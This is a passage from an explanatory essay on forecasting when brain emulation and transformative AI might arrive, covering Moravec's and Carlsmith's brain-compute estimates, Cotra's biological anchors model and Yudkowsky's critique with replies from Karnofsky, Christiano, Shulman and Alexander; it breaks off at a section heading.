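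But the pace has not been steady. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. He bases this on three inventions. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. Protein "barcodes" from the nonprofit E11 Bio give each neuron its own colour. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at these prices, but the estimate has dropped from billions to hundreds of millions in three years, which shows how unreliable the long-run trend is.

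However, cheaper maps don't solve the problem for worm modellers, who have had a map since 1986. Measuring how neurons behave requires living animals, and those measurements have improved less dramatically. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008.

### When a human emulation might arrive

That starting date is the year of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which set out what whole brain emulation would involve when the idea was still largely theoretical. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Sandberg's median estimate for when the technology will first become available is 2064.

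Schons gives an earlier but conditional date. He thinks that with about $100 million, researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, in three to eight years. If they succeed, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay it to the late 2090s at the upper end.

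He also expects the first emulations to be generic brains, built from many individuals' data, rather than copies of particular people with their memories. So Schons could be right about the late 2040s without contradicting Kaufman's prediction that nobody would be uploaded this century.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong memo by djbinder, asks whether any of this could happen before AGI. It divides the problem into scanning and "functionalization". Scanning means reading out which neurons connect in one particular brain, through which synapses, and how strongly. Functionalization means learning the general rules by which neurons work. Some of those rules describe how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds or seconds, and biophysicists understand them fairly well. The rest are update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change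 over hours and days as an animal learns.

djbinder considers the update rules the greatest uncertainty. Because mapping synapses destroys the brain, researchers can't look at the same synapse again the next day. They can take repeated measurements from neurons in a dish, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all affect memory through chemistry that current models leave out. An emulation without update rules might act plausibly for a few seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. With slightly wrong rules, it might gradually come to resemble the original person after years of taking a drug.

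Finding the rules would cost, by the memo's estimate, about $100 million if a million measurements on cultured neurons are enough, and $5–10 billion if it takes a hundred million. Nobody knows which is closer. No instrument can collect this data from a living brain, which is awkward for the missing-data view. The worm plan of Haspel and colleagues wouldn't supply it either, because it leaves out learning.

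The memo concludes that human emulation is decades away unless AGI comes first. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, while the earliest expert dates for emulation are in the mid-2040s, so the two sets of forecasts have essentially no overlap. Even with superintelligent AI to do the research, emulation would probably take another year or so, because cultured neurons need one to three months to mature and someone would have to test the method on a mouse before destroying a human brain. Schons likewise doubts that AI will speed up the work enormously, because so much of it involves handling tissue.

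The two are not independent, since the memo relies heavily on Schons and the 2025 survey for its emulation dates. The lack of overlap also depends on the memo's AGI forecast. If AGI took until the 2060s, the order would be uncertain again. Still, the view that the worm was merely neglected doesn't imply an early human emulation, and most of its supporters expect AGI to arrive first by another route.

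### Why a rate of progress needs a measure of effort

A reader of niconiconi's *Whole Brain Emulation* said that projecting from worms to humans, as Kaufman did, was like asking in 1860 how many subway tunnels New York would have in 1940. The heavy industry needed to dig them didn't exist yet, so the rate of digging in 1860 was no basis for a forecast.

Slow progress can be weak evidence that a problem is hard when little work has gone into it. Suppose emulating a worm would take 100 person-years if the problem is fairly easy and 10,000 if it is very hard. If the whole world spends six person-years on it, the effort will fail in either case, so the failure gives no reason to think the problem is hard rather than easy. The real record is a little more informative, because OpenWorm and others have also worked on the worm for years, but they were mostly building models without the measurements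 that the models needed.

Even in the rocket comparison from the same discussion, which was meant to show how long a neglected technology can take, the delay was much shorter once somebody had paid for the work. Another reader replied that the experimental DC-X had landed on its tail in 1993, 22 years before SpaceX's booster, on a budget of $60 million.

Because little effort has gone into emulating the worm, anyone predicting when a human brain will be emulated has to forecast budgets as well as science. The low effort doesn't prove that the worm is easy to emulate or that human emulation is imminent. The memo's author thinks that spending on the scale of AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much on it before AGI arrives.

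## The view that brain-scale compute is enough

Most forecasters who expect AGI to arrive before a human emulation expect it to come from training. They treat the brain mainly as evidence that a certain amount of computation can produce human intelligence. On this view, once engineers can afford a comparable amount, they should be able to train a machine to match that intelligence without learning how the brain works. To predict a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much the brain computes and how much more computation training will take, then work out when someone will be able to pay for it.

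### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began estimating the brain's computing power in the 1970s, when his computers were too slow even for simple vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought those computers were fast enough and that the field instead needed theoretical breakthroughs.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists know what it does and robot vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs roughly 100 computer instructions to produce each signal, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions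 per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up by volume gives 100 trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) instructions per second.

The retina figure is based on programs that did the retina's job. Scaling it up to the whole brain is much shakier, because that assumes the rest of the brain does as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina. If Moravec had scaled by neurons instead, the answer would have been 10<sup>12</sup>, because by the paper's own figures the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina.

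Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain. This is consistent with his estimate if Kasparov's brain played chess at about one-thirtieth efficiency, which Moravec found plausible. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

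Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, records how his estimates changed:

| Year | Operations per second for a brain | Basis | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | Switching operations in brains and circuits | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
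| 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Retina, scaled up by volume | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The estimate rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had started to fall faster. In the 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that the cheap hardware would arrive in the 2020s. He allowed longer for the robots than for the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

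Moravec's evidence that intelligence would follow from hardware was the history of his own field. Computers running a million instructions per second could track a white line, and those running 100 million could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors when computers were slow, and learned from examples once computers were faster. He expected big computers, perhaps with 1,000 times a robot's computing power, to do the learning and pass the results to the robots.

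He meant the figure for efficient programs that reproduce the overall function of groups of about a thousand neurons, not for emulation. It works out to about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. The worm's entire nervous system is smaller than one of those thousand-neuron groups.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned a more careful look at the same question. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

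- Add up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- Take a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, and scale up, as Moravec did.
- Use the brain's energy supply, and the physical limits on computing with a given amount of energy, to set a ceiling.
- Use the amount of communication inside the brain as a guide to how much it computes.

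In outline, the first method estimates the brain's compute from the signals crossing its synapses. A human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second on average. If each signal is equivalent to 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain performs roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Carlsmith argued that learning and the brain's other signalling processes would not add enough to change that range.

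Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, and gave a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Dettmers, whose estimate included the electrical activity in each neuron's branches, had given 10<sup>21</sup> as a lower bound. Much of the gap comes from their disagreement over how much of a neuron's activity a machine would have to reproduce.

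Carlsmith's conclusion that the computing power is enough also assumes that someone has the right software, which he said may be very hard to create. He was estimating hardware, and his report gives no date for AI.

### From running a brain to training one

In a review of Cotra's model, Scott Alexander (2022) asked why there was no human-level AI when a supercomputer in Japan could already perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, a hundred times Carlsmith's central figure. He answered that training a network takes far more computing than running it. Training a human-level network on the kind of machine that runs GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would have taken tens or hundreds of years.

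Cotra's model is an attempt to include that cost. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks when a developer will be able to afford to train a single transformative model, one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI (TAI). It proceeds in five steps:

1. Estimate the FLOP needed to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Lower that requirement over time as algorithms improve.
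3. Forecast how many FLOP a dollar will buy each year.
4. Forecast the most that anyone will spend on one training run.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 to get the affordable FLOP, and find the year in which it reaches the requirement.

The first step is the one that needs biology. Cotra began with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for the brain and raised it to 10<sup>16</sup> for the machine, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones and partly from rough comparisons between AI systems and animals such as honeybees. A typical network that performs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training it is then

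training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup>

where *F* is the model's FLOP per second of experience and *P* is its number of parameters. The term *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup> is the number of examples it must learn from, which grows with its size. In one worked example Cotra uses *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, and those values give about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> examples for a model this large.

*H* is the horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, but the results of running a company might take years to appear. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to about 32 years.

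The case for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution gave animals that ability by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, so telling which of two models learns better might take about as long. But horizons could be shorter because people can reward a model for steps they know lead to good results later, and can break long tasks into short pieces of reasoning. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, in which case the horizon would be short.

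### The six anchors

The formula yields three anchors, for short, medium and long horizons, and Cotra added three more. These are the median requirements with 2020 algorithms, and the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network; examples last from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
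| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network; examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network; examples last from 9 hours to 32 years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
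| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra ran the calculation with a range for each quantity. Using single central values instead gives totals two to twenty times higher than her medians for the three horizon anchors.

The lifetime anchor starts from a much lower figure than the table suggests. A brain that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by adulthood. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because machines learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person at almost any job involving language.

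She then ruled out requirements below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and gave less probability to those between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>, which moved the lifetime median to 10<sup>28</sup>. Her reason was that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a similar amount were enough for transformative AI, some rich company would probably have built it already.

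The genome anchor comes closest to relying on knowledge of biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far less than a description of every synapse would take, so evolution must have found compact instructions for growing a large brain. Perhaps engineers could search for something equally compact. Cotra doubted they could find it soon, because they would have to understand how the genome builds a brain or invent something as good. She also thought that if genome size set the amount of training, it should already have been possible to make a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person for a couple of million dollars, and nobody had made one.

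### One anchor worked through to a date

Cotra considered the medium-horizon anchor the most likely. Under that anchor, training would take 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020, so the training would have cost about $300 quadrillion, thousands of times what the world economy produces in a year.

Three trends reduce the gap. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two years, until they have cut it a thousandfold. A dollar buys 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025, and that amount doubles every two and a half years. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. That ceiling was about $200 billion in 2020 and rises by 3 per cent a year.

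| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | $1 billion | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| 2035 | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | $32 billion | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 2040 | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $180 billion | 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 2044 | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | $400 billion | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

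The lines cross in about 2044. This simplified calculation assumes that every trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit. If progress slows as the limits approach, the lines will cross later. The full model also gives each anchor a wide spread of possible requirements, so each anchor produces a range of dates.

The algorithm trend had the least evidence behind it. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because image researchers had been working on a narrow problem with a clear benchmark. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective, quotes her as saying that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her estimate of this trend later proved to be the model's most damaging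 error.

### The result

Combining all the anchors gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The last figure could not exceed 90 per cent because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was high enough. She rounded the median to 2050. When she released the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were still "very much in flux".

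Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the raw estimates ran from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. He tried dropping the genome anchor, cutting the spending ceiling to 0.1 per cent of GDP and slowing the fall in computing prices all at once, though he also made algorithms improve faster. The median date moved only to about 2065.

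The dates cluster largely because the model assumes decades of fast exponential growth. In the worked example, the gap between required and affordable compute shrinks tenfold about every two and a half years while all three trends are running, so even a hundredfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about five years. After algorithms and spending reach their limits in the early 2040s, closing a tenfold gap takes about seven and a half years. The dates would spread out if growth stopped early. Because their agreement depends on the assumed growth, it is not good evidence that the anchors are right.

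Some defenders use the model to set bounds on AI timelines rather than to predict a date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for this purpose, as he explains in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Epoch AI, a research group that published a guide to the model, similarly describes the date for training one enormous network as a "soft upper bound". Training such a network is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, and someone may find a more efficient way first.

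### Nematodes and the evolution anchor

The worm has a small part of its own in this model. The evolution anchor supposes that engineers will search for intelligence about as efficiently as natural selection did, so it adds up the computation in every animal's nervous system from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra multiplied three rough figures:

- 10<sup>16</sup> seconds since the first nervous systems, which appeared about 600 million years ago
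- 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any one time
- 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second for each animal

The product is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. The second and third figures both describe nematodes, the phylum of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Cotra based the figure of 10<sup>4</sup> on *C. elegans*'s roughly 7,500 synapses and treated the average ancestor as a nematode.

Alexander's retrospective describes all other animals as a rounding error, but Cotra's own estimates for nematodes and humans alive today are close. She estimated that nematodes together perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, and that seven billion humans perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If each nematode has about 300 neurons, nematodes have about 500 times as many neurons as humanity does, but her figures imply that a human neuron does about 350 times as much computation as a nematode neuron. Humans add almost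 nothing to the total over the 600 million years because there were so few of them, or none, for nearly all of that time.

The retrospective also gives the anchor as 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) re-examined the anchor and confirmed that the original is 10<sup>41</sup>. Their own energy-based upper bounds were lower, at 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup>.

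One objection is that the sum counts only nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that simulating the world in which animals evolved would take computing power too. A reply in the same discussion suggests that training might look more like playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time, which would limit the extra computing power needed.

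Cotra thought the anchor was probably too high in other respects. Natural selection used far larger populations than a search needs, and survival is a noisy test of an animal's ability because it depends a lot on luck. She estimated that AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution. If machines needed as much computation as evolution to match its results, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

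If a worm's nervous system computed a thousand times more than its synapse count suggests, the anchor would rise to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP, and the chance of transformative AI late in the century would fall a little. The median of 2052 would hardly change, because this anchor has only a tenth of the weight and, on the simplified arithmetic above, its requirement is unaffordable until the late 2070s even without this increase.

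### Why failure with the worm seems not to matter

Emulating a worm requires finding the particular values that its synapses and cells have, whereas training a network requires only values that work, and nobody has to know them in advance. The training program starts with arbitrary parameters, measures the network's errors, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Many different settings may work equally well, and none of them has to resemble a brain.

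This is why the two fields can judge the same result so differently. The Hiroshima worm failed as an emulation because its machine-learned connection strengths weren't those of a real worm, but it worked as an exercise in getting a network to produce a behaviour.

Cotra makes a similar point about ordinary neural networks, whose design she calls "very agnostic" because it requires little understanding of how the brain works. Her model uses the brain only as proof that a machine of a certain size can be intelligent. A rough count of synapses and signals is enough for that, and biologists could make it without knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

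I find this reply convincing against the simple argument that human-level AI must be far off because nobody can copy the worm's 302 neurons. Researchers can train an AI without the missing parameter values that prevent them from emulating a brain.

### What the view still assumes

The view does depend on biology, however. It assumes that a machine needs roughly as much computation as a brain to do the same task, so that one machine FLOP does about as much useful work as one FLOP attributed to the brain. Cotra's central estimate is that a machine needs ten FLOP for each brain FLOP, with wide uncertainty on either side.

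Small errors here have large effects, because a model that needs more FLOP per second usually also has more parameters and therefore needs more training examples. Cotra estimates that a tenfold increase in model size raises the compute needed for training about a hundredfold. In the simplified calculation, that increase moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to about 2059, and a thousandfold increase moves it past 2100. A tenfold decrease moves it to about 2037.

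So the worm could still affect these forecasts indirectly. If experiments showed that its neurons do thousands of times more useful computation than we would estimate from counting its synapses, and that the same is true of larger brains, brain-scale compute would be much further away than Cotra thought. The failure to emulate the worm doesn't establish either of these things.

The remaining assumption is that, given enough compute, training can find a program that works and developers will have suitable data and environments to train it on. Cotra acknowledged that training might get stuck on poor solutions however large the network. She nevertheless gave an 80 per cent chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, though she could see someone defending a figure as low as a third. Her main evidence was that simple training methods had already produced many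 useful abilities, including language skills that a transformative system would probably need.

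## The view that biology cannot date an engineering success

Cotra used brains and evolution to estimate how much computation an advanced AI requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that biology can't supply that estimate, however careful the calculation. He wrote the piece as a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, then with a stranger on the internet, then with Open Philanthropy, and he invented most of his opponents' lines.

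### What a forecaster would need to know

Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available each year
- how much researchers know about building minds
- how much computing power an AGI needs at each level of that knowledge

Forecasters can graph the available computing power. But nobody has a good measure of the relevant knowledge, and we know almost nothing about how much power an AGI would need at a given level of it. As knowledge accumulates, the power needed falls while the power available rises, so at some point there must be enough. He is therefore confident that AGI will come eventually, but he can't predict when from this.

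He illustrates the problem with a joke law: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Even if we knew the law was true, we couldn't use it to predict when the world would end, because nobody knows today's minimum.

Yudkowsky argues that the brain can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because it shows only how much computation evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's. He compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we don't know the details on either side.

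### From Moravec to Cotra

Yudkowsky reads Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as predicting strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to the predicted date, but strong AI did not follow.

Moravec may not have made that prediction, which weakens this example. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the dialogue, quoted a passage predicting that the necessary computing power would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030. He took Moravec to expect large effects from AI between those dates. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

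In about 2006, the stranger on the internet added up the computation in every brain that existed before modern humans and concluded that AGI was nowhere near. Yudkowsky recalls the total as roughly 10<sup>43</sup> operations, a hundred times Cotra's later figure. The calculation corrected an omission in Moravec's, which included the computation needed to run a brain but not the computation needed to find its design. But people would repeat evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind, and Yudkowsky thought they were bound to find a method that needed less computation. He didn't foresee that it would be gradient descent, which now trains neural networks by making small repeated adjustments.

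Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made the same mistake with a different biological quantity, using the training of a brain-sized network in place of evolution's search. She did allow for better algorithms by assuming that the compute required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that assumption to the period from 2006 to 2021, where it implies about a fiftyfold gain. Researchers using 2006 techniques should then have been able to match any 2021 AI system with fifty times its compute.

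He didn't believe they could. In 2006 they were only starting to train networks more than a few layers deep. A year later, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to improve a single model by giving it much more compute. The best argument in the dialogue is that a new method can make large amounts of compute useful for the first time, which a steady percentage discount on the old method doesn't describe.

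### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also accuses forecasters of settling on a date that sounds reasonable. He cites a law attributed to Charles Platt, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median, rounded to 2050, was thirty years away when she made it. Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biologically inspired estimate that AGI is thirty years away.

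The forecasts he discusses fit the law only loosely. One is his own, from when he was a teenager.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (as Yudkowsky reads him) | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Vernor Vinge, science fiction writer | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |

Vinge knew about Platt's law and may have been alluding to it.

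A larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, drew Platt's law on a chart of past forecasts collected by AI Impacts and thought it held up well for a half-joking rule. Holden Karnofsky disagreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021), because he thought a proper trend line would put the date more than thirty years out. Barnett ran the regression and found that Karnofsky was right. When Barnett removed every forecast later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

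The law counts against a method only if the method's date keeps moving back as time passes, so a single forecast of thirty years is little evidence against it. Open Philanthropy's character makes this point in the dialogue, saying that Cotra's method would also have given a date near 2050 if used in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that people keep trying this and it has never worked. But the dates in the table come from different people using different methods, some of which didn't rely on biology, so they are better evidence about forecasters' habits than about any one calculation.

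Karnofsky added that the report doesn't necessarily lead readers to an estimate of around thirty years. His own median after reading it was forty years away, while several people he knew had medians of fifteen years or less.

### Uninformative or too late

Near the end of the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character points out that two of Yudkowsky's claims are hard to reconcile. He has said that a biological estimate provides almost no information about when AGI will arrive, but also that Cotra's dates are too late. If her number is meaningless, it is unclear how he can know which way it is wrong.

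He concedes that there is "some justice" in this. In his view, the biological estimate by itself provides very little information, and he expects AGI sooner for a separate reason, his own picture of AI. He refuses to name a year, but admits that he acts like someone whose median is well before 2050.

The case for earlier dates therefore needs its own support. Yudkowsky's main reason is that researchers rarely forget how to do things and have every incentive to look for more efficient methods. He also thinks brains are wasteful. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel many things that a chip could do more efficiently one after another. He calculates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. One commenter, jacob_cannell, replied that brains are already close to the limits for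 any practical conventional machine, which would leave less room for improvement in hardware. But Yudkowsky's argument about serial computing doesn't depend on energy.

Yudkowsky offers a compromise for readers who insist on using biology. In 1960, the known way to produce AGI with the least computation, given unlimited hardware, might have been to rerun evolution, which would take 10<sup>43</sup> operations. Gradient descent reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude. Further discoveries should bring it closer to that of a single brain, so an estimate based on today's methods will probably be too high. He admits that this is a clever argument for people making a mistake he can't talk them out of. Anyone who accepts that biological quantities are uninformative can't rely on it.

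Past failures don't support the claim about dates either. As Scott Alexander pointed out in 2022, Moravec's error, if he made one, was expecting AI too early. Yudkowsky was using that failure to discredit Cotra while arguing that she expected AI too late.

### Why a bound is safer than a median

The soft upper bound partly answers the problem of unknown methods. If Cotra's expensive route works, transformative AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford it, even if nobody finds a cheaper one.

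The possibility of a better method makes an estimate of the median arrival date less reliable than an upper bound, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that brute-force training will certainly work and become affordable in 2050, and that each year from 2020 there is a fixed chance that somebody finds a much cheaper method and uses it at once. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, AI will most likely arrive in 2050. At 3 per cent, the median date is about 2043, and at 10 per cent it is about 2027. Nobody knows the real chance, so nobody knows the median, but AI arrives by 2050 in every case.

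The bound depends on brute force working. If it has only an even chance of success in this example, and the chance of finding a more efficient method is 1 per cent a year, there is a 37 per cent chance that AI has not arrived after 2050.

Yudkowsky disputed the bound because he thought it "tentative and probably false" that the existing kind of network could reach human intelligence if made large enough. If someone scaled up the design behind GPT-3 to the size that Cotra calculated for a brain, he expected it to stop improving at roughly the level of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Karnofsky replied that the claim was "tentative and probably true". He didn't expect that exact design to work, but he thought something not too different was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it.

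Their disagreement at this point is about neural networks, and no amount of data on brains would settle it.

Cotra treated her result as a central estimate, not just an upper bound. She thought her method overstated the time needed because it ignored other routes, but also understated it because data, testing or regulation might delay a project that could afford the compute. She judged that these errors roughly cancelled. Yudkowsky's criticism is much more damaging to that judgment than to the upper bound Karnofsky defended, because there is no particular reason why the errors should cancel.

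### Replies from the track record

Karnofsky answered the comparison with 20 watts by saying he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if its power use were only now approaching the brain's, if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if no better measure were available. He believed all of this was true of computation. His case for using computation therefore depends on a pattern observed in AI, and he doesn't need to show that chips and neurons work alike.

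He also thought Moravec's forecast was impressive for a prediction made decades ahead about a technology nobody knew how to build. He was comparing it with the common intuition that AGI was nowhere close and could be ignored. Christiano similarly told Yudkowsky that anyone who says a forecasting method has failed should name one that did better over the same period. Yudkowsky doesn't name one in the dialogue. He thinks good advance warning may not be available until about two years before the event. He could be right, but research funders still have to choose between projects that would produce results in five years and projects that would take thirty.

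The top-voted comment on the dialogue came from Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute. He argued that forecasters should focus mostly on modelling hardware, because over the history of AI computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. In experiments that ran old and new software on old and new machines, hardware also tended to account for more of the progress. Shulman thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". AI was years behind Moravec's schedule, partly because computers had stopped getting cheaper as fast as Moravec expected, but the boom had come at roughly the level of compute he predicted.

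In chess, whether hardware or software mattered more depends on the comparison. Christiano considered Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship. Its makers could have won with about a fiftieth of the compute if they had used modern algorithms, or spent less than a thousandth as much on compute if they had used modern hardware, so hardware seems to have mattered far more. But if the goal is to play as well as a program from 2015, software seems to matter more, because the old algorithms can't reach that level on any realistic amount of hardware. AGI would also be a level of performance nobody has reached before, so the comparison with 2015 seems more relevant, and it favours Yudkowsky.

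Alexander tried to judge the dispute in 2022 and summed up the objection with a story about a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist decides that a ship must be as big as the Moon to do the same. Ships double in length every 18 years, and the scientist extrapolates to a launch date of 2052. (Alexander admitted to fudging the numbers to get that year.) The forecast relies on ship length, which is easy to measure, and leaves out the invention of the rocket.

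Alexander nevertheless gave the report some weight, for two reasons. In comparisons that Christiano had compiled, natural designs usually beat human ones by a few orders of magnitude, a large but finite gap. Shulman's argument also gave him reason to think that new methods tend to appear once the compute to develop them is available. But he endorsed the report only weakly, writing, "I do not make an update of literally zero". Its date was already close to what he believed from surveys and prediction sites.

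*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 LessWrong post, defends Yudkowsky's objection to the method. Rough estimates work when every input is roughly right. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one input is unrelated to the truth, so is the answer, and averaging it with other such answers doesn't help. The post regards the evolution anchor, whose total comes mostly from nematodes, as a sign that Cotra's other anchors are unreliable too. That inference is too strong, because the evolution anchor's oddity has no bearing on the figures for a brain-sized network. The anchor also makes some sense as a ceiling, since engineers can presumably search at least as intelligently as natural selection. The warning about averaging still applies to the figures for a brain-sized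 network, because Cotra had only a loose idea of some of their most important inputs, including the horizon length.

### What the worm adds

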